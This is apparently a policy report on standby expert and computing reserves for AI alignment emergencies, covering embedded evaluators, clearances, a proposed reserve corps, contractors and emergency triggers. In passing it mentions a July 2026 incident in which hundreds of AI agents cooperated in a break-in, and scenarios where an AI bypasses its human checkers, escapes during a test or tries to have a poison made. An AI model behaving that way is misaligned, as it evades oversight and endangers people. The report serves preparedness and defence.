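Both companies have since arranged for outside evaluators to be in place before the next emergency. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and narrower publishing rights. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in mid-November and named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which builds tools for understanding AI systems) and Goodfire (an interpretability company). Each group works on an agreed range of questions and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

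These arrangements should save time, since the assessors will already know the company's systems and staff. The assessors could also supervise reservists. If each of the six METR staff could supervise four, Anthropic could take in 24 without using its own experts as supervisors. Anthropic would first have to agree to admit them, and its contract with METR may not provide for that.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. But bank examiners have legal powers, while METR is there because Anthropic agreed. People who work beside a company's staff for years may also come to see things as the company does. Rotating them would help, but each rotation would lose some of the familiarity that makes them useful. METR is on both companies' lists, so two emergencies in the same week could leave it short-staffed.

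Reuters reported that on 3 December the White House said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline helps put into effect a voluntary accord from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may have to start before they know which standards to check against.

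People can disagree about who is qualified. In July, OpenAI used CrowdStrike to check what had happened on its networks, and METR and Redwood to study why the agents had behaved as they did. A security firm may be unable to explain a model's behavior, and METR didn't assess the extent of the breach. To critics of July's terms, independence is also a qualification, and a group that needs a company's permission to work there isn't fully independent. METR can answer that few others have investigated a real incident of this kind, though it has an interest in the matter. A company that hires one firm by the deadline may satisfy the accord but still lack some of the skills it would need.

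### A delay as an opportunity

Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026. No incident had prompted it, and smaller-scale research continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, so most of its value must come from the work people do during it.

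How much they can do depends on how soon they can start. METR's investigation took 28 days from agreement to publication, so a team with signed terms could finish a similar one with two weeks to spare, or five days if it first needed nine days to agree on terms. Reservists whose processing took 26.5 days, the average for Britain's returning nurses, would have about 15 days left to work. Anthropic also plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, and that wait would end before those reservists could start.

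## Who could be called up: experts, contractors and computing power

Few people could search a suspect AI model for hidden aims, and an emergency would make most of them busier in their existing jobs. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents work on technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022. The pool of 1,250 in the earlier stocking example would be about twice that size.

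### A field of about 600 people

The count covers 67 active organizations. The figure for each is an informed guess based on its team page, its staff's LinkedIn profiles and its research. The count leaves out people who work on safety only part of the time, and readers soon suggested that it was low. One thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. Another noticed that estimates for past years keep rising as new names are found, and suggested that the true total might be 50 to 100% higher, or roughly 900 to 1,200. The field had also been growing by 21% a year. At that rate, the count of 600 would rise to about 770 by December 2026.

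Regrouping the figures by employer shows how many of these people already have a role in an emergency:

| Employer | Technical safety staff | Of these, at organizations classed as interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta | 90 | 40 |
| METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire | 94 | 44 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 370 | 38 |
| Total | 604 | 122 |

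The second row consists of the four groups that OpenAI has since taken on as embedded assessors. If OpenAI and Anthropic had emergencies in the same week, only 38 of the 122 people in the last column would work at an organization that wasn't already involved. That column is rough because it puts each organization in a single category. For example, all 40 of Anthropic's staff count as interpretability researchers and none of DeepMind's do, although DeepMind has an interpretability team.

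The figure of 90 for developers is probably too low. The Institute for Law & AI writes that the leading AI companies employ hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security, though that is a wider definition. More researchers would help a company deal with its own emergency, but they would add little to an outside reserve, which would find them the hardest people to borrow.

Newcomers are much easier to find. One estimate put the number of people finishing AI safety fellowships in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500, more than three times the 600 or so people counted in the field. Most of them would need supervision from those same 600. Some will also soon work for developers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a grantmaker at the funder Coefficient Giving, describes a participant in REMIX, Redwood Research's month of mass interpretability work, who went on to work on alignment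 at OpenAI. In the funder's 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, seven named REMIX or an earlier Redwood course among the four main influences on their careers. Rehearsals like REMIX can evidently produce experts, but the organizers can't count on those experts being free two years later.

### Which skills a government would need

The most detailed study of calling up such people is *Building AI surge capacity*, which the Institute for Law & AI published with two other research groups in November 2025. It draws on interviews with current and former US officials, consultations with outside experts and searches of public records. It describes seven AI crises that could plausibly happen within two to five years and lists the kinds of expert each would require. In three of them, an AI system misbehaves: a military warning system bypasses the people who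 check it, an AI agent built for spying escapes during a test, and a drug-discovery agent tries to have a poison made.

| Kind of expert | Example of their work | Needed in how many of the seven crises | Needed in how many of the three with a misbehaving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Finding deception, tracing it across model versions | 7 | 3 |
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Interpretability, alignment, control | 6 | 3 |
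| Multi-agent safety | Finding and breaking up collusion between agents | 4 | 3 |
| Engineering, hardware and monitoring | Rolling back or shutting down a running model | 4 | 2 |
| Adversarial defence | Removing back doors | 4 | 1 |
| Data integrity and forensics | Tracing contaminated training data | 4 | 1 |
| Systems safety and governance | Checking a model's controls against standards | 1 | 0 |
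| Application-layer security | Blocking attempts to trick a model through its prompts | 0 | 0 |

An appendix adds a ninth kind, security engineering, which covers such work as storing model weights safely.

The counts are a reason to recruit evaluators and alignment researchers first. Multi-agent specialists are likely to be in short supply. All three crises with a misbehaving AI require them, and so did the real one of July 2026, when METR had to work out how hundreds of agents had cooperated. The 2025 head count includes only 11 people at organizations that specialize in multi-agent alignment.

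Seven invented scenarios can't show how likely each need is, and the researchers warn that the real crisis may resemble none of them. They therefore favour a flexible reserve over one built around a fixed list of needs. Their interviewees also stressed that few people have real expertise in both AI and another field, such as biology or computer security. Such people can translate between specialists, who would otherwise not have time to learn each other's vocabulary before the crisis ended.

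### Hiring, clearances and conflicts of interest

The researchers looked for legal routes by which the US government could hire an outside expert quickly and for a short time. They found three that were promising, though even these routinely take three to six months:

- The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets an agency borrow staff from universities and nonprofits, and the lender can go on paying them. It excludes companies run for profit, and so most of the people who know the newest models.
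- Expert and consultant appointments are open to anyone. But the person may not do work that the agency's regular employees do, and the pay stops at a rate of about $163,000 a year.
- Schedule A appointments have fewer limits on the work. One version, for critical needs, might take only days or a couple of weeks to arrange in a crisis, but it lasts at most 60 days in a year.

Under the first route, an agency can and should sign a loan agreement years ahead. The lender may still cancel it at any time, and is most likely to when it needs the experts itself. In a crisis that affects everybody, such an agreement could be as unreliable as Britain's contracts for masks.

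Security clearances take even longer. A Secret clearance usually takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. This higher clearance costs the agency more than $5,000, which is small compared with a year's standby fee of $20,000. Agencies can issue interim clearances, but some restrict the work so heavily that these are of little use. Many agencies also reject people who have used illegal drugs in the past year, including marijuana that was legal under state law, which rules out some candidates from Silicon Valley.

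Security clearances also lapse. A contractor who has had no access to classified information for more than 24 months needs a new clearance, so a reservist first called up after three years may no longer have a valid one. A yearly exercise with classified material should prevent this.

Only US citizens can get a full clearance. Most people in the United States with a PhD-level background in AI were born abroad, and although some have become citizens, the rule excludes a large part of the field. The rule may be unavoidable for a crisis in a military system, but an emergency at a private company needn't involve classified information, at least at first. A government could therefore keep two lists, a short one of cleared citizens and a longer one of people whose identity, skill and loyalties it has checked in other ways. If it kept only the first, it could turn away the best available auditor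 for a case involving no state secrets.

Conflicts of interest are harder to get around. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, and criminal law bars federal employees, even temporary ones, from working on a matter that would directly affect their own finances. An engineer with OpenAI shares would probably need a waiver before investigating an OpenAI model for the government. Restrictions also apply after the government work ends, and lawyers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have interpreted them to mean that staff who work on a matter for the government can't work on it again when they return. Two weeks' service could therefore bar a researcher from later work on the model they investigated.

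Most of these personal rules don't apply to contractors, though an agency still has to make sure that a contracting firm doesn't gain an unfair advantage. Nonprofit researchers are the obvious people to start with, because they have fewer conflicts, since they seldom hold shares in their employer, and the government can borrow them under the first route. But the nonprofits with the most relevant experience are small, and METR and Apollo Research have already promised staff to the developers.

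### A reserve corps and "zero-hour" retainers

The researchers' most ambitious proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps. It would work roughly like this:

1. Congress gives one agency a programme office, a budget and the power to appoint reservists. The executive branch could do some of this alone, but with less freedom over pay.
2. The office recruits people by skill, using the list of expert types, from companies, universities, nonprofits and independent research.
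3. It sponsors their clearances and settles conflicts of interest at once. The reservists stay in their ordinary jobs.
4. It designates them "special government employees", who may serve up to 130 days a year under somewhat looser ethics rules and can keep drawing a salary from their employer.
5. Reservists and agencies train together, perhaps twice a year and alongside AI conferences that many of them attend anyway.
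6. When a crisis comes, agencies ask the office for people and it assigns them, so that agencies don't bid against one another. Reservists have job protection like that of military reservists.

The proposal deals well with slow paperwork but is weaker on keeping skills current, because it relies mostly on people's ordinary jobs for that. This is reasonable for someone who audits models every week, but less so for an academic who hasn't examined one in two years. Twice-yearly exercises would help if they included actual audits as well as practice in who reports to whom.

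No agency is ideally suited to run the reserve. The Department of Homeland Security has the most experience of emergencies, but several researchers at leading AI companies told interviewers they would be less likely to join a programme it ran. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main group for testing AI models, has the relevant expertise but had just over 20 staff at the time of the study. If each supervised four reservists, the centre could take in about 80, but it would have to stop all its other work.

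A "zero-hour" retainer is a simpler arrangement. An agency signs a contract with an expert or a firm and gives the people involved security clearances and badges in advance. These people then carry on with their normal work and bill the government only for the hours they work after it calls them up.

The weakness is that nobody gets paid for being available. The stocking rule depends on the yearly cost per ready person, h/r. A retainer without a fee brings h close to zero, but it may also bring r close to zero, because a firm that earns nothing by keeping an auditor free will put the auditor on another client's project. The agency could then have a long list at almost no cost and find that nobody on it is available. A modest fee, paid only if the named person answers test calls, would probably be worth the money.

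Agencies can also sign framework contracts with several firms, which then compete for each order. These contracts are useful for large jobs, but contracting specialists told the researchers that issuing an order takes weeks, and sometimes a month or two. For a two-week emergency, the agency would have to write the order and choose the firm beforehand. It also needs its own experts, because the rules require officials who can judge a contractor's work rather than just accept its recommendations.

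The White House has since adopted the basic idea of a corps in its AI National Security Strategic Reserve. The deadline for starting work on the reserve passed in the autumn, but no roster appears to be public. The reserve has no budget of its own, so it can't easily pay for the training and clearances that make up most of the corps proposal.

### Tech Force and the executives in uniform

The US government has moved faster to recruit technologists in general. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute describes the US Tech Force in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026). Announced in December 2025, it places cohorts of 1,000 fellows in federal agencies for one or two years, mostly in teams of 30 to 40. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month. This suggests that many technical people will consider a limited spell in government, but expressing interest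 isn't a commitment, and the number can shrink a lot, as it did with Britain's returning nurses.

Mahmood also proposes a Tech Force Reserve, whose members would keep their private jobs and serve up to 130 days a year as special government employees. He suggests Congress authorize $100 million for a pilot at the Pentagon. At the top ordinary federal salary of $195,200, that would cover pay and clearances for nearly 1,000 people serving all 130 days, or about 8,000 serving ten days each. Since 8,000 is several times the highest estimate of how many people work in technical AI safety, a program with this budget would run out of specialists to recruit long before it spent the money.

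A third scheme already exists on a tiny scale. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four senior technologists, from Meta, OpenAI, Palantir and Thinking Machines Lab, as lieutenant colonels in its reserve. They were to serve about 120 hours a year.

| Scheme | People | Service | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Tech Force | 1,000 in each cohort | Full-time for one or two years | Announced in December 2025 |
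| Tech Force Reserve | Not fixed | Up to 130 days a year | Proposed in March 2026 |
| Army Reserve executives | 4 | About 120 hours a year | Commissioned in June 2025 |

Tech Force fellows already have full-time work in their agencies, so the Tech Force isn't a reserve. They could still help in an emergency, as hospitals' own staff did during the pandemic, because they will have accounts, badges and colleagues. But officials would be making a large mistake if they counted 1,000 fellows as emergency capacity for alignment, because agencies are hiring them mainly to build and adopt technology.

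The four officers owe the Army 480 hours a year between them, or 12 weeks of one person's time. They can advise generals and perhaps persuade colleagues to join, but they won't be reading transcripts. They are also the clearest example of the conflict of interest, since some of their companies sell to the armed forces. The scheme does show that the government can commission private-sector experts without making them give up their jobs.

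### Contractor pools already in use

AI organizations already pay large numbers of outside experts for piecework. METR, for example, has them attempt tasks to measure how long the tasks take skilled people, then compares AI systems against those times. A 2025 METR study used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. METR found many of its contractors through its staff's professional networks. The contractors had about five years of relevant experience on average and could earn bonuses for succeeding and for working quickly.

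On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, or 51%. Some tasks were hard by design and people could give up, so this rate doesn't measure competence. But it suggests that in an emergency, experienced, motivated people who start an unfamiliar job may still fail to finish it about half the time. If two people were given the same job, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 76% if their failures were independent, and lower if some jobs were too hard for everyone.

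Commercial vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor recruit people, including doctors, lawyers and programmers, to write and grade training material for AI developers. They could probably find several hundred people to label transcripts within days, which no government reserve can yet do.

Their record on confidentiality is less reassuring. Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale had kept confidential material from clients including Meta, Google and xAI in online documents that anyone with the link could open. In an alignment emergency, a leak like that could expose a dangerous model's flaws or show other copies of the model what the auditors were looking for. The same month, Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion, and OpenAI began winding down its work with the firm. A rival can become part-owner of a vendor within a year of an institution vetting it as neutral, so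 the contract should require a new ownership check before each activation.

Turnover is also high. In September 2025 xAI dismissed about 500 of the people who labelled its data. Workers on short contracts have little reason to stay available for one client, and when they leave, they take what they learned about its systems with them. Vendors therefore suit work that an institution can explain in an hour, check by sampling and strip of sensitive details. The more an auditor needs to know about the model's internals, the better it is to use people the institution already knows.

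### Owning chips and renting them out

As AI agents take over more of the reading and testing, computing power becomes a reserve of labour. Ajeya Cotra led technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in 2024 and later helped METR investigate the July break-in. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, she pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their published safety plans that they expect AI systems to do more and more of the safety work. One of her ideas was for an organization to buy chips, rent them out in normal times and redirect them to safety work when it becomes urgent.

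Invented figures show why this is attractive. Suppose a fund owns 1,000 chips and can rent them out 80% of the time at $2 an hour, earning $14 million a year. Tenants who may have to leave at an hour's notice will pay less, perhaps 30% less, which would cost the fund $4.2 million a year. Using all the chips for two weeks would cost only about $380,000 more in lost rent. The $4.2 million could instead pay the standby fees of 210 experts at $20,000 each. But chips don't need retraining after a long period on standby, and renting them out regularly tests whether they work.

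The chips lose value as faster ones appear, and the fund has to make sure it can actually evict its tenants, which it could test once a year without warning. A fund that planned only to rent chips when the emergency came would be repeating the assumption about masks, since others might want the chips in the same week.

Cotra also argued that computing power isn't enough without access to the best models. An outside fund's chips can run only models whose weights it can obtain, and developers keep the weights of the strongest ones to themselves. In July 2026 Hugging Face managed with a downloadable model on its own machines. METR's researchers depended on OpenAI's model and on the speed that OpenAI allowed them. An institution should probably have both some chips of its own with a tested downloadable model and a contract that guarantees a minimum speed on a leading model. The institution's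 own system would be slower and less capable, but no developer could switch it off.

The largest reserve of computing power belongs to the developers, who could free it by interrupting a training run. None of them had pledged a specific amount of AI labour to safety when Cotra spoke, and none appears to have done so since. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the alignment of superhuman AI, but the team never received it, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Fortune the following year. A pledge would be more useful if it specified who may claim the chips, how soon they must be free, and how outsiders can check.

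Cotra also worried that funders would approve spending too slowly. Funders have small staffs. Coefficient Giving's 11-person field-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025 and made up a third of the organization's capacity for AI grants, which implies about 33 people in all. A staff that size can't review dozens of urgent proposals in a week with its usual care. A funder could do most of the review in advance by approving a sum that a named group may spend as soon as a stated condition is met, but it would have to accept that some of the money will be spent on false alarms.

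### Who may declare an emergency

A reserve also needs someone with the authority to call it up. Existing laws mostly cover when a developer must report an incident, not who can call up a reserve. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York will require one within 72 hours of a safety incident. The EU's code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five for serious cybersecurity breaches.

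The shortest of these deadlines apply only to incidents involving physical danger or damage, so they would probably not cover a model that seems to have a hidden aim but has hurt nobody. California gives developers 15 days to report other critical incidents, and a two-week emergency would be over before then. A reserve that waited for an official report could easily miss the period when it would be most useful.

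China has the most developed framework. In September 2025, its national cybersecurity standards committee issued guidelines for AI services that sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Under the guidelines, which follow the four phases the country uses for floods and epidemics, companies should prepare for emergencies, monitor their systems continuously for early signs of trouble, act quickly to contain an emergency, and review their response afterwards. Zhang and colleagues add that a company in trouble might call on experts vetted in advance, who would be standby capacity in the sense used here.

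The main advantage of severity levels is that people argue about them before the emergency. Officials also get regular practice with the system because they use it for ordinary disasters. But as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, China's current rules mainly address harmful content and security breaches, and grading by harm has the same drawback as the reporting laws. Zhang and colleagues would like companies to test for dangerous capabilities and decide in advance what each result will trigger. That comes closer to what an alignment reserve needs, because a test can give a warning before anyone is hurt.

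A developer can easily change triggers that it sets for itself. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that one company can't solve the problem alone. There may be good reasons for such a revision, but a reserve shouldn't depend on a threshold that the company under suspicion can rewrite. A regulator, or outside assessors already working at the company, should also be able to activate the reserve.

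How much evidence they should need depends on what a false alarm costs. Calling 60 auditors for three days at $1,600 a day each costs $288,000. If each auditor would prevent a loss of $1 million in a real emergency, as in the stocking example, the call is worthwhile whenever the chance that the emergency is real exceeds about one in 200. But anyone who strictly followed this rule and acted on such a weak suspicion might call the whole pool for 199 false alarms, and most members would stop answering long before then.

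A better rule is to start with a small call-up. Six auditors cost less than $10,000 for one day, so it is reasonable to let one person on duty call them on a hunch. If the auditors can't explain what they see, they can ask a second person to call the full pool. Only shutting down a widely used model or commandeering a company's computers needs approval from a minister or a court. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts follows similar logic.

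The Institute for Law & AI points out that if the law lets an agency hire reservists only during a declared emergency, the agency can't recruit and clear them beforehand, and it has a motive to stretch the definition of "emergency". The power to enrol reservists should therefore be permanent, with limits on what they may do and for how long.

Funding arrangements can also delay a call-up. The researchers suggest a regular budget from Congress, repayments from the agencies that borrow reservists, and disaster funds, which would be available only after the government declares an emergency. Having to repay would make an agency hesitate in the first hours, when it has the least evidence and a few auditors could do the most good. The standby budget should therefore cover at least the first few days of any activation, without anyone's permission. After that, the government could charge the developer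 whose model caused the alarm, as long as a developer that reports the problem itself pays less than one that waits for someone else to notice it.
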